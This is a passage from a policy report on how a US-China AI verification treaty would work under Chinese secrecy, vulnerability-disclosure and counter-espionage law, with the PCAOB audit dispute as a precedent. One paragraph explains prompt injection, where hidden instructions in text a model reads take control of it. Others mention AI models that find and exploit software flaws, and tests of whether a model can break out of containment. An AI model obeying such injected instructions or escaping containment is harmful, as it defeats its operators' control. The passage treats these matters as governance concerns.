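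A series of declarations reveals more than a single one. If the same developer later declared a second run of this size on the same chips that took 46 days, a foreign laboratory would learn that its utilisation had risen to about 50 per cent, and so how much its engineers had improved. The secrecy law's article on combined data gives officials grounds to worry about this. A treaty could address part of this worry with yes-or-no proofs, which would let the secretariat confirm that a run stayed under a limit without seeing the inputs.

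### Warnings about software flaws

AI systems now find unknown flaws in software used worldwide. A government that discovered such a system, or lost control of one, would have reason to warn others, but its evidence would consist largely of unpublished flaws. Such a warning is one of the most likely uses of the planned incident channel between China and the United States, and Chinese law specifically restricts it.

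China's rules on security vulnerabilities in hardware and software date from July 2021 and took effect that September. According to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a note by Duan and Xie from the law firm Han Kun, a company that makes a hardware or software product must report flaws in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The note mentions no such deadline for researchers and companies that find flaws in other people's products, and the rules only encourage them to report to the ministry.

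Others read the duty more broadly. Yin and colleagues apply the two-day deadline to network operators as well. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, includes flaws in products that a company only uses. It cites the case of Alibaba Cloud. Regulators suspended a partnership with the company after it failed to report a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool that Alibaba does not own. After that, a careful Chinese AI laboratory would surely report any flaws its models found.

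People and organisations that find, collect or publish flaws may not give undisclosed information about them to anyone overseas except the product's maker. This exception makes the rule narrower than some descriptions suggest. A Chinese researcher who found a flaw in Microsoft Office could tell Microsoft, but not the US government or a treaty secretariat. Those who break the rule risk a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and, more seriously, suspension of their business or loss of their licence.

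The restriction covers only undisclosed flaws, so it would no longer apply once a flaw was published. Researchers normally have to wait until the maker has fixed the product before publishing. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must assess the flaw jointly with the maker and report to the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which decide on release. Publication could work for a flaw that everyone needs to know about, but not for a confidential warning between two governments.

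The rules bind companies and individuals, and Duan and Xie list no equivalent ban for the ministries. The simplest lawful route would therefore be for the laboratory to send a warning to the industry ministry, which would pass it to the national authority to send abroad. Officials would still have to check the warning under the secrecy and data rules. The laboratory must report to the ministry within two days, but no published deadline requires the ministry to inform a foreign government.

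Reports made this way can also reach China's intelligence services. Cary and Del Rosso found that the industry ministry must share them with the police and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency centre. Partners of CNCERT/CC's database have access to the reports, and they include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security and a contractor for the Chinese military. The membership lists are good evidence of who can see a flaw before the maker has fixed it, but weaker evidence of what happens next, because the study could not follow individual flaws from a report to an attack. Microsoft considered the rules a likely cause of a rise in 2022 in Chinese attacks that used unknown flaws, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

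An American official who sent China a detailed warning would have to assume it might reach the same offices. American agencies also keep some software flaws secret for use in their own operations, so a Chinese official would be right to have the same concern about Washington. CNCERT/CC has incident-response arrangements with at least 31 foreign counterparts, which suggests that some technical exchange is possible despite the mistrust. The list of partners and the agreements are not public.

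AI makes the problem larger. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 companies, with at least 1,190 researchers, that supplied at least 1,955 flaws a year to a separate database run by the Ministry of State Security. In 2026 the Chinese security company 360 introduced a model that its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called the Chinese Mythos, after a model from the American developer Anthropic. He said it had found 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*. If a fair share of the unconfirmed flaws are real, one company's model has found as many flaws as those 151 companies supplied in a year.

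China could give the United States a useful warning about such a system without describing any software flaw. It could say that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in a common operating system without human help, that copies of the model have leaked, and roughly when. The 2021 rules do not seem to cover this, since it is information about an AI system. The flaws themselves could go to the makers of the affected products, as the rules permit, and an American maker could then inform its own government. Splitting the warning would be slower than sending everything at once, and the United States would have to trust the claim about the model until the makers confirmed the flaws.

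It is less clear whether the 2021 rules cover weaknesses in AI models themselves. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, to take control of what it does. The police bureau's December notice lists prompt injection among the flaws peculiar to large models, and uses the same Chinese word, 漏洞, that appears in the title of the 2021 rules. That doesn't settle whether the rules apply, since the notice was not interpreting them. But if officials treated an injection technique as a flaw in a network product, a Chinese safety tester who discovered one in a Chinese model could not share it with a foreign safety institute before publication. If the technique also worked on an American model, the tester could warn the American developer but nobody else abroad.

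### What Chinese developers already publish

The Chinese company 360 voluntarily disclosed, as marketing, how many flaws its system had found, how many the government had confirmed, and that it trailed American models by 20 to 30 per cent. An AI agreement would call for similar facts about a dangerous capability.

The Chinese company 360's claims about the flaws it finds are weak evidence because they also serve as marketing. Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) reported in April that an earlier 360 system had found close to 1,000 unknown flaws, including some in Microsoft Office. The figure came from a study by the research group Natto Thoughts, which drew on 360's own statements. But Microsoft credited researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with one flaw in the core of Windows, which it-daily's *AI vulnerability scanning* says raises questions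 about 360's version of events. A company can easily publish a total because it doesn't reveal any individual flaw, but that also makes the total hard for outsiders to check.

Official bodies mostly publish descriptions of procedure. In June 2026 the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a body that China founded, released findings from visits to Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and several security companies. The committee reported that the companies had controls at every stage from training to public release and required internal safety evaluations, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). In a slightly more technical report in July, the Cyberspace Administration said that DeepSeek screens incoming training data for malicious samples, that MiniMax blocks requests to write viruses and phishing software,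 and that Zhipu checks for users who change their purpose partway through a conversation. A foreign government could learn from this which risks the companies look for, but not how often the safeguards fail.

The Guangdong laboratory has gone a little further by issuing a report that describes the structure and development of the province's 195 filed models. It also plans to work on cross-border governance with Hong Kong and Macau and on assessing AI agents. This is a modest start, but a provincial laboratory with a common test set could compare models and publish the results by category without releasing the questions.

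Developers have sometimes been more open about training than officials have. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gave the number of chips in the cluster and the chip-hours used for training, two of the figures a treaty secretariat would most want. The company evidently saw no legal bar to publishing them at the time. A developer planning a much larger run in 2027 might be more careful, especially if the commerce ministry adopts its draft controls on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

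## Foreign inspectors in China: site access, espionage law and personal risk

Foreign inspectors examine records in China that would otherwise have to be sent abroad, so much of the legal risk moves from companies to individuals. Suppose the logs of the 58-day training run don't match the developer's declaration, and the treaty secretariat requests managed access to the data centre. It sends two engineers and an interpreter, all foreigners. They plan to count the chips, read the logs, question staff, run some tests and take their notes home.

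| Step | Main rule | Who can clear the way |
|---|---|---|
| Entering China | Counter-Espionage Law, Article 34 | Ministry of State Security |
| Bringing laptops | Counter-Espionage Law, Article 25 | Head of a state security bureau, who decides whether officers may check them |
| Entering the site | State Secrets Law, Article 40, if the site is closed | "Relevant departments", which the article does not name |
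| Questioning staff | Counter-Espionage Law, Article 4 | Whichever office can release the information |
| Probing the network | Critical infrastructure regulations, Article 31, if the site is designated | The competent authorities |
| Taking notes home | State Secrets Law, Articles 28 and 29; data export rules | Secrecy authorities; Cyberspace Administration |
| Leaving China | Counter-Espionage Law, Article 33 | State security organs |

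### What counts as espionage

Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) defines espionage to include acts by foreign organisations and individuals with no connection to a spy agency. They commit espionage if they steal, "spy out", or illegally buy or provide state secrets, intelligence, or any other documents, data, materials or articles related to national security or interests. The definition also covers Chinese companies and citizens who act "in collusion" with them.

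According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 2023 amendment to the Counter-Espionage Law gave information about national security and interests the same protection as state secrets. But no classification procedure identifies which information belongs to this wider category. When a case may be criminal, secrecy offices decide whether the information is a state secret or intelligence. The law does not assign an office to decide whether an ordinary chip log relates to national "interests". The state security officers on the case would have to decide that first, and a court might review their decision later.

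An authorised inspection probably falls outside the definition of espionage. If the operator has permission to hand over a log, the inspector hasn't stolen it and the operator hasn't provided it illegally. "Spying out" is harder to rule out, because the law doesn't define it and an inspector's job is to find things out. The term ordinarily suggests secret or unauthorised enquiry, which doesn't fit questions that China has agreed to in a treaty. But the law has no exception for treaty work, and its list ends with the open-ended "other espionage activities", so an inspector would be relying on a reasonable interpretation rather than an express protection.

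The permission also has to be valid. If the national authority approved the release of a log and another ministry later showed that the authority had no power to do so, the operator might have provided it illegally. Whether someone had committed espionage could therefore depend on the unsettled question of who can approve a declaration.

An inspector's legal risk could depend more on their employer than on the information they collect. Chinese law treats accepting any task from an "espionage organization" or its agent as espionage. The US government might well want to lend the secretariat specialists from its intelligence agencies, since they have experience working out what a foreign facility does. These specialists could meet the definition of espionage as soon as they arrived. Barring intelligence staff from inspection teams would remove this problem, but it would also exclude some of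 the best-qualified inspectors.

An investigation might continue even if an inspector showed that their conduct did not meet the law's definition of espionage. Under Article 70, the law's relevant provisions also apply when state security organs deal with other acts that endanger national security.

### Arrival and device checks

Under Article 34, the Ministry of State Security can have a foreigner refused entry if it thinks that person may endanger national security once in China. It does not need evidence of past wrongdoing. An agreement could reduce the risk of a refusal at the airport by having each side approve a list of inspectors well before any visit.

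Article 25 of the Counter-Espionage Law allows officers on a counter-espionage assignment to examine electronic equipment, such as an inspector's laptop, if the head of a state security bureau in a larger city or at a higher level approves. The Ministry of State Security set out the details in two sets of procedural rules, in force since 1 July 2024. The rules for administrative cases have 140 articles and those for criminal cases have 360, according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of State Security releases documents on administrative law enforcement procedures* (2024).

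Under the main provisions, which CISTEC has translated into Japanese, officers normally need a written inspection notice to check a device. In an emergency they can check it on the spot by showing their identity cards, but they still need the bureau head's approval. The device's holder or a witness must be present. If officers can't do the check there, they may have the holder bring the device to a place they choose. They can also order the holder to stop using it until the danger has passed, which could halt a foreign inspector's work even if no one accuses the inspector of a crime.

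Critics and the ministry disagree about when officers may use these powers. In Radio Free Asia's *New rules let China's state security police check people's devices* (2024), the legal scholar Lu Chenyuan says officers can stop people and search their devices without a warrant or a criminal investigation. On 28 May 2024 the ministry said it was absurd to claim that everyone entering China would have their phone checked. It said checks must serve counter-espionage work and be limited to people connected with it, not ordinary visitors. It added that general administrative law lets officials act first in an emergency and seek approval afterwards, whereas its own officers need approval beforehand.

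The two accounts are compatible. The officers' own superior, not a court, gives approval, and the state security organs decide who is connected with their work. They are far more likely to include a foreigner who has come to examine a strategic data centre than a tourist. Travellers told Radio Free Asia that they had seen officers looking through phones at the border before the rules took effect. Those reports are anecdotal and concern border guards and customs staff rather than state security officers.

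An inspector's laptop might also hold confidential American declarations. Article 11 requires state security officers to use what they find only for counter-espionage and to keep trade secrets confidential, but Washington would be unlikely to consider that enough protection. Refusing to cooperate is also risky, because under the 2024 rules two officers can issue a formal warning on the spot to someone who refuses assistance that the law requires. Inspectors would probably be safest bringing no files and using computers that both governments have examined.

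Inspectors' measuring instruments also need clearance. Chinese law forbids people to possess or use specialised espionage equipment illegally, and the Ministry of State Security decides what counts. A power meter seems harmless, but a device that records electrical signals from a server could be hard to classify. The ministry would therefore need to approve the equipment list, even if another office negotiated it.

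### Getting into the building

Article 40 of the State Secrets Law covers military restricted zones, military administrative zones, and other places, or parts of places, that are state secrets and not open to outsiders. Nobody may open them, or widen the access already allowed, without approval from the relevant departments. A guarded data centre doesn't necessarily fall into any of these categories.

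The article would probably not cover a purely commercial cluster. If the army rented a fifth of the cluster, officials could close those halls and leave the others open, because the article applies to parts of a site as well as whole sites. Partial closure would be compatible with managed access along an agreed route.

The ban on widening access causes more trouble. Suppose the team counts 40,000 chips on its route and asks to look behind a locked door for the other 10,000. If the hall behind it is closed, the site manager can't lawfully agree. The team would have to wait for approval from a department the article doesn't name, and an operator with something to hide could move equipment in the meantime. An official with authority to extend the route would need to travel with the team or be available by phone.

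The Counter-Espionage Law gives site managers another reason to refuse entry to foreign inspectors. Under the law, "key entities vulnerable to espionage" must protect their confidential premises with measures such as isolation and closed-off management. The law doesn't list these entities, but a leading AI laboratory would be an obvious candidate. Its security manager would want written confirmation that admitting inspectors would not breach this duty.

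Inspectors could avoid the site rules by reading the logs elsewhere in China, but the Ministry of State Security might still be involved. Under Article 21, anyone who builds, alters or expands premises in a security control area near an important state body or military site needs a permit from a state security organ. A reading room in central Beijing could easily fall within such an area.

### Questions to staff

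An engineer who explains a training log to foreign inspectors faces a greater legal risk than they do, because the engineer is Chinese, knows much more and will remain in China after they leave. If officials later decided that the explanation went beyond what they had authorised, they could treat it as illegally providing information to a foreign organisation.

Under Article 54 of the Counter-Espionage Law, Chinese authorities can impose administrative penalties for espionage that falls short of a crime. An individual faces a warning or a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, and possibly up to 15 days' detention. A company faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan. The maximum fine is higher for anyone who made large illegal gains, and state security organs can advise other agencies to suspend a company's business or revoke its licences. The same penalties apply to anyone who gives information or help to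 a person they know is engaged in espionage. This knowledge requirement should protect an engineer who believed the inspection was lawful.

Staff must also promptly report any espionage they discover, and the law provides for rewards for reports. If an inspector asked a question that was not on the agreed list, such as which military units use the cluster, a nervous engineer might reasonably report it. State security officers could then question everyone in the room, who would have to answer truthfully under Article 32.

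This makes a confidential interview almost impossible. Staff interviews are most useful when employees can contradict their employer, but an employee in China would have to assume that state security officers could question them about anything they said. Submitting written questions in advance and having a Chinese official present for the answers would lower the personal risk considerably, but it would also give the developer time to rehearse.

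### Testing the model and probing the network

The team might want to put questions to the model to see whether it has a dangerous capability, or examine the network to see whether the operator has hidden servers or altered its records. Examining the network may come under China's rules on critical information infrastructure, meaning networks and systems whose failure could seriously harm national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest.

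The State Council's 2021 regulations name sectors such as energy, finance, public communications and the defence industry. AI isn't among them, but the definition is open-ended, and a data centre that runs a bank's systems could qualify. Each sector's regulator decides which facilities to designate. The law firm Han Kun notes that the regulator must inform the operator and the Ministry of Public Security but need not publish the result, probably for confidentiality. The secretariat would therefore have to ask whether a site was designated. If the facility changed significantly, the regulator could make a new decision within three months of the operator's report.

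According to Yin and colleagues, Article 31 prohibits vulnerability scans and penetration tests (attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses) on a designated site unless the competent authorities have approved or authorised them in advance. China Briefing's *Critical Information Infrastructure in China* confirms that the ban applies to any individual or organisation. The Cyberspace Administration coordinates protection of these facilities and the Ministry of Public Security supervises it, so negotiators would probably start with those two.

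Asking a model ordinary questions doesn't probe the infrastructure it runs on. The rule is more likely to apply if the team searches the network for undeclared servers or tests whether the model can break out of its containment system. The team could keep a containment test away from the protected network by running a copy of the model on separate machines, but it would have to search for hidden servers on the real network.

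Hacking into critical infrastructure, or into the network of a unit that handles secrets, also counts as espionage when a spy agency or its agent does it. A tester with no such connection falls outside that part of the definition. This is another reason to keep intelligence staff off the team, since a scan that might otherwise look like a technical breach of procedure could look like espionage if one of them ran it.

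### Notes, mistakes and the way out

An inspector's notebook could contain a state secret even if every figure in it came from a conversation. Article 29 of the State Secrets Law prohibits illegally copying, recording or storing secrets, and taking secret documents abroad requires approval. The Counter-Espionage Law separately sets a penalty of a warning or up to 10 days' detention for unlawfully obtaining or holding documents or data classified as state secrets, if the conduct isn't a crime. Officials wouldn't have to show that the inspector meant to pass the notes to anyone.

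Suppose an inspector who is allowed to read one hall's logs accidentally sees a military customer's work on a screen. She hasn't stolen anything, and "spying out" would be a strange description of an accident. Her position would be worse if she wrote down what she saw, and much worse if she went back for a second look. The law has no express exception for accidents, but the 2024 rules require investigators to establish a suspect's state of mind as well as their actions. If she reported the mistake at once, she would have good evidence of innocence.

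If an inspector's notes contained a state secret, her Chinese escort would have to report it. Article 47 of the State Secrets Law requires citizens who discover a leak to take remedial action immediately and inform the body concerned, which must then tell the secrecy administration. An agreement could set out a joint procedure for such cases, in which the two sides seal the notes and record what happened before anyone starts an investigation.

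Such a procedure would need a limit, however. An inspector's most valuable finding is something nobody authorised her to see, such as a room full of undeclared chips. If the host could seal or destroy every note that went beyond what she was authorised to see, it could remove the evidence of its own violation. The secretariat would need to be able to report at least that it had found a discrepancy, and roughly how large it was, before the two sides decided what to do with the details.

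If state security officers suspected an offence, they could summon the inspector for questioning, normally for up to eight hours and for up to 24 in complicated cases. A state security organ at provincial level or above can also bar anyone suspected of espionage from leaving China. Article 33 sets no maximum length for the ban. The organ must lift it when the reasons for it no longer exist, but the organ itself decides when that is.

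The rule for Chinese citizens is broader. The Ministry of State Security can stop them from leaving for a certain period if it believes that, once abroad, they may harm national security or cause significant losses to national interests. This goes beyond the travel limits in the secrecy rules, because it could stop an engineer who holds no secret-bearing post and is not suspected of wrongdoing.

The ministry can instead deport a foreigner or order them to leave, and deportation brings a 10-year ban on returning. Either decision is final, whereas people can challenge most other administrative penalties by applying for reconsideration within 60 days and then suing. Expulsion is much milder than detention for the inspector, but it could still damage the agreement because the ministry could remove the most experienced inspectors one at a time.

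Serious cases can become criminal. *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, says the 2023 law created administrative offences alongside the criminal ones, which are mainly in the Criminal Law's chapter on endangering national security. The wider category of documents and data seems to matter mostly for administrative cases. In a possible criminal case, secrecy officials determine under Article 38 of the 2023 law whether the material was a state secret or intelligence. This suggests that an unclassified log could support a charge based on information alone only if it counted as "intelligence".

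The fifteen-day limit applies to a single administrative penalty, not to detention as a whole. Radio Free Asia reports that police have held dissidents and rights lawyers for fifteen days and then moved them to criminal detention or to "residential surveillance at a designated location". Nothing in the law would prevent police from doing the same to an inspector on an agreed visit, although the inspector's position is very different.

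### Detentions and official replies

China has detained at least 17 Japanese citizens under the Counter-Espionage Law since 2014, according to Chinascope's *China Intensifies Anti-Espionage Measures with New Regulations and Nationwide Efforts*. They include an executive of the drug company Astellas detained in March 2023, before the revised law took effect. Five of the 17 were still in custody in mid-2024.

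Seventeen is a small number compared with how many Japanese people have worked in or visited China since 2014, and it doesn't show what any of the seventeen did. It is poor evidence of the risk to an inspector who has the government's written consent. But it shows that the authorities use the law against foreigners, including at least one employee of a well-known company, and a specialist considering joining an inspection team would probably pay more attention to that than to the statistical risk.

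In May 2024 Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council cited the new device rules in a warning to people planning to visit the mainland. CISTEC told Japanese businesses that officers might also apply the rules when enforcing laws that seem to have little to do with spying, such as those on maps and advertising. CISTEC's reading is broader than the ministry's own account, which ties device checks to counter-espionage work.

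Chinese official statements present the law as necessary and restrained. *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision* (Liu, 2024), published in the state-run Global Times to mark the revised law's first year, credits the security agencies with stopping several foreign operations, including one by Britain's MI6. When the ministry released its procedural rules, it promised that every case would withstand scrutiny from the law, the Chinese people and history. Earlier that month it had publicised 10 "typical" espionage cases, including those of the Canadians Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. A foreign inspector would find it hard to check whether the ministry keeps its promise, because evidence in such cases is likely to be secret.

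### Immunity for inspectors, and the people it leaves out

The usual protection against these risks is inspector immunity, a promise by the host state not to arrest, search or prosecute inspectors for their official acts. The Counter-Espionage Law has no exemption for diplomats or treaty inspectors, so immunity would have to come from the agreement and any Chinese law implementing it. It would need to cover papers and devices as well as people, since authorities could otherwise seize an inspector's laptop without making an arrest. It would also have to override exit bans and continue after the inspector left the job.

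Giving inspectors immunity for official acts leaves open who decides which acts are official. If Chinese state security officers alone could decide, they could remove an inspector's immunity by ruling that a second look at a screen went beyond her role. Leaving the decision to the secretariat alone would give China no protection against a spy on the team. A reasonable compromise would let China demand an inspector's immediate withdrawal but let only the secretariat, which China helps to govern, lift her immunity.

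None of this protects the Chinese engineer or the company. Immunity might increase the pressure on them, because officers could question or punish only them. An engineer who expects this will say as little as possible, and the inspectors may mistake that caution for concealment. American engineers working on a cluster that also served intelligence agencies would be just as guarded with visiting Chinese inspectors.

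Article 4 offers some help because it treats providing information as espionage only if it is done illegally. Before a visit, the national authority could therefore give the company a written authorisation naming the site, the subjects that could be discussed and the staff who could answer questions. This would offer little protection unless it bound the Ministry of State Security and the secrecy offices as well as the authority that signed it.

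Staff would also need a safe way to decline questions. The agreement could let an engineer reply that a question lay outside the authorisation, and treat that reply as the Chinese government's refusal rather than the engineer's. The dispute would then move to officials who could resolve it. The secretariat would get less information from the visit, but it could record the refusal and ask the government to explain it.

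### The Ministry of State Security's view

Any such authorisation would need the support of the Ministry of State Security, which has become more visible and prominent in recent years and appears to have gained political influence under Xi Jinping (Greitens, 2025).

Writing in a Cyberspace Administration magazine in September 2026, the minister, Chen Yixin, called AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers (English translation by David Cowhig). According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he warned that foreign intelligence agencies were using automated tools to collect "key national data, trade secrets and citizens' privacy". He also wanted stronger security reviews, a platform for monitoring AI risks, and specific laws on AI research and use. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) reports that in April he had listed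 espionage and the technology contest between great powers among six categories of threat to China.

An inspector who asks for chip counts and training logs wants much the same information that Chen accuses foreign spies of collecting. His article also calls for a fair and open system of international AI rules, but that is too general to count as support for letting inspectors in.

Chen's other concerns might make inspection more attractive to the ministry. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking capabilities. He did not claim that anyone had used either against China. Under a reciprocal agreement, Chinese inspectors could visit the American data centres where developers train such models. The ministry would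 have to weigh that access against the risk of admitting Americans to Chinese data centres.

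## How the dispute over inspecting Chinese auditors was settled

Chinese officials long withheld audit papers, partly on secrecy grounds, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator that checks the work of accounting firms. China agreed to open the files in August 2022, after more than a decade of dispute, and PCAOB inspectors have since gained access to them. This is the closest precedent for the access an AI agreement would need, although the two cases differ in important ways.

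### Why China refused

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Any accounting firm that audits a company listed on an American exchange must let the PCAOB inspect its work, wherever the firm is based. Inspectors judge the auditor, not the company, by reading the audit work papers, which record what the auditor checked and found.

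In 2022, Gary Gensler chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB. He wrote in *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations* (Gensler, 2022) that more than 50 jurisdictions had complied and two, mainland China and Hong Kong, had not.

Chinese rules gave officials several grounds for refusing inspections. Han Kun's *柳暗花明* (2022), a law firm's note on the dispute, describes an October 2009 confidentiality rule for companies listing overseas. The rule set a procedure for disclosing secret and sensitive files, and required on-site inspections by foreign regulators to be reported or approved beforehand and led by Chinese officials. Article 177 of the Securities Law now bars foreign securities regulators from collecting evidence directly in China. It also bars anyone from sending documents about securities business out of the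 country without the consent of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and the other departments concerned. But the same article lets the CSRC set up cooperation with its foreign counterparts, which gave officials a legal way to grant access.

The two sides took several steps toward a settlement. An American delegation went to Beijing in July 2011 for what the PCAOB's chairman called "accelerated efforts", according to the Journal of Accountancy. In late 2012 PCAOB staff watched the CSRC inspect one of the Big Four accounting firms. In May 2013 China signed a memorandum agreeing to provide audit papers for enforcement cases, unless the papers contained state secrets. The main disagreement remained unresolved, because the PCAOB still wanted to inspect firms in China, alone or with Chinese regulators, while China wanted it to rely entirely on Chinese supervision.

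Chinese officials also insisted on reviewing the papers before the PCAOB saw them, and said access was possible only under a cooperative agreement. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) quotes the PCAOB's reply that it had faced similar legal requirements elsewhere and had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. This is one party's account, but it suggests that the wording of Chinese law was not the only obstacle.

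A US official went further in a 2022 speech that NetEase republished, calling any claim that audit papers contain national security material "questionable at best". That seems too dismissive, since the auditor of a state-owned shipbuilder could easily come across a naval contract. China's concern was reasonable for some files but a weak argument for withholding all of them.

### The threat of delisting

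The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December 2020, set a penalty for this refusal. The PCAOB decides whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from inspecting "completely". The SEC then identifies the listed companies that use the affected auditors, and those companies must make extra disclosures in their annual reports. Under the original law, the SEC would ban trading in a company's securities after identifying it for three consecutive years. A company could therefore lose its American listing because of its government's position, even if its own accounts were accurate.

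The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong on 16 December 2021. It named 35 mainland firms and 28 in Hong Kong, including local branches of the Big Four, according to Conventus Law (2022). Only 15 of the firms had recently signed audit reports for the affected companies, but the PCAOB calculated that those 191 companies were together worth about $1.9 trillion.

By 22 August 2022 the SEC had confirmed that 159 companies were at risk. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* put the earliest trading bans in 2024. Companies could try to avoid a ban by going private or listing elsewhere, but Han Kun thought only a limited number of the roughly 200 affected met the conditions for doing so.

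In *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect, Investigate Chinese Firms* (2022), Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said that access was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created. She had an interest in praising Congress, but the timing supports her account. Nine years of talks had not produced inspections, but China signed an agreement 20 months after Congress passed the law. China also had its own reasons to settle. A Xinhua report in Xinmin Evening News (2022) said that keeping overseas listings open would benefit both countries' markets, and that more than 280 Chinese companies had shares trading in the United States.

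### Two accounts of one agreement

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* describes two accompanying agreements, covering inspections and investigations. The regulators published only summaries, which emphasised different things.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
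|---|---|---|
| Choice of firms and audits | The PCAOB decides alone, without consulting Chinese officials | The two sides coordinate their plans in advance |
| Audit papers | Inspectors see complete papers with nothing blacked out | The PCAOB obtains the papers through Chinese regulators |
| Sensitive data | A view-only procedure covers items such as personal details | Special procedures cover personal information and certain other data |
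| Interviews | The PCAOB has direct access to all staff involved | Chinese regulators take part and assist |

The US and Chinese accounts of the agreement are easier to reconcile than CFO Brew's *The US and China say they've reached agreement on audits* (2022) implies. The article took the Chinese wording on advance coordination to suggest that Chinese officials would oversee the investigations. But the PCAOB could choose an audit by itself and then tell the CSRC which papers and people it needed, and Chinese officials could sit in on an interview without deciding who was questioned or what the inspectors asked.

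The arrangement let each government keep a principle it cared about. The PCAOB kept its independence in choosing cases and reading files. China could say that no foreign regulator had collected evidence on its own, because the papers passed through Chinese regulators, a role also described in Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022). The Chinese regulators' involvement probably also provided the official approval that the Data Security Law's blocking provision requires.

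The "view-only" procedures applied only to selected pieces of information, and Gensler said the PCAOB had used similar procedures in other jurisdictions. By the American account, inspectors could still keep any information they needed to support their findings, including restricted data, and could pass it to the SEC to use for any of its purposes. China therefore accepted that a foreign enforcement agency might use the files. It would be much less likely to accept this for records of AI training.

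The agreement was reciprocal on paper. The Chinese summary said that each side could inspect accounting firms in the other's territory. In practice the United States was the one seeking access, so Washington probably gave up little by agreeing to reciprocal terms.

### The first inspections

The PCAOB tested whether the signed agreement gave it access by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, from September to November 2022. Williams said the team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than normal.

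According to its *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the results, the PCAOB picked two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and told neither the firms nor the Chinese authorities of its choice until after the agreement was signed. It then looked for the kinds of audit that China had previously kept closed, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries.

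The inspectors began with five audits and ended with eight. They added one at each firm after learning more about work the firms had done for other auditors, and a third because of new information one firm disclosed on the first day of fieldwork. Being free to add cases matters as much as being free to choose the first ones, since a host that knows the full list beforehand can prepare for it. Inspectors under an AI agreement would need similar freedom if they found a locked hall.

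Inspectors read thousands of pages in Hong Kong. To test the transfer procedure, the PCAOB asked for one batch of documents halfway through the fieldwork and another at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. The CSRC also arranged testimony in October and November from witnesses on a list the PCAOB had sent on 22 August, four days before the signing. Miller Canfield notes that the agreement let the PCAOB question witnesses directly and bring its own stenographers.

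Some access had begun earlier. In March 2022 the PCAOB opened investigations of two mainland firms and one in Hong Kong, and in April the CSRC started helping with the PCAOB's requests for documents. There was no new agreement at that point, and China had not amended the State Secrets Law or the Data Security Law. Existing law evidently allowed officials to release at least some papers once they decided to.

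On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB found that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its 2021 findings. It said Chinese officials had provided everything it requested, on time and without redactions. The finding is strong evidence of access, because the PCAOB had deliberately picked difficult cases and would have faced criticism in Congress for accepting less. But it is the PCAOB's own assessment of an agreement it had negotiated, and it rests on eight audits at two firms.

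The inspectors also found many potential deficiencies in the audits. The PCAOB considered their type and number consistent with those found in first inspections in other countries. It published its first inspection reports on the Chinese firms in May 2023.

### Working in Hong Kong

The agreement covered mainland firms and some Hong Kong firms that kept their papers on the mainland. Hong Kong's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, promised all necessary assistance within its powers.

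Hong Kong has its own legal system, so working there probably reduced two of the difficulties that AI inspectors would face. The PCAOB's staff did not have to carry out the first inspections on the mainland, where the Securities Law restricts foreign investigators and the Counter-Espionage Law applies. Chinese officials could also review mainland papers before releasing them to the Americans.

This arrangement suits documents better than data centres, which inspectors would have to visit in person. An AI developer could send its training logs to a reading room in Hong Kong. Sending them there rather than to one in Beijing would take them out of the mainland, so the data export rules might apply.

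### What a complete file leaves out

An audit file contains only what the company gave its auditor and what the auditor wrote down. Inspectors with "complete" access to the work papers can therefore read every page without learning about a secret contract that the company kept out of the file.

The 2009 confidentiality rule made this kind of filtering more likely, because it required companies to follow a procedure before disclosing secret or sensitive files during an overseas listing. A careful company would sort its documents long before any American inspector arrived. In April 2022, four months before the agreement, the CSRC published a draft revision of that rule for comment, so officials were revising companies' disclosure rules while they negotiated inspectors' access to auditors.

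Sorting documents early can help both sides, because the company protects what it must and foreign inspectors receive a file that needs no redaction. This works for audits because an inspector often doesn't need to read a military contract to judge whether the auditor tested the company's revenue properly. If the missing document accounts for a large part of the revenue, its absence is a problem for the auditor too, and the auditor should have recorded it.

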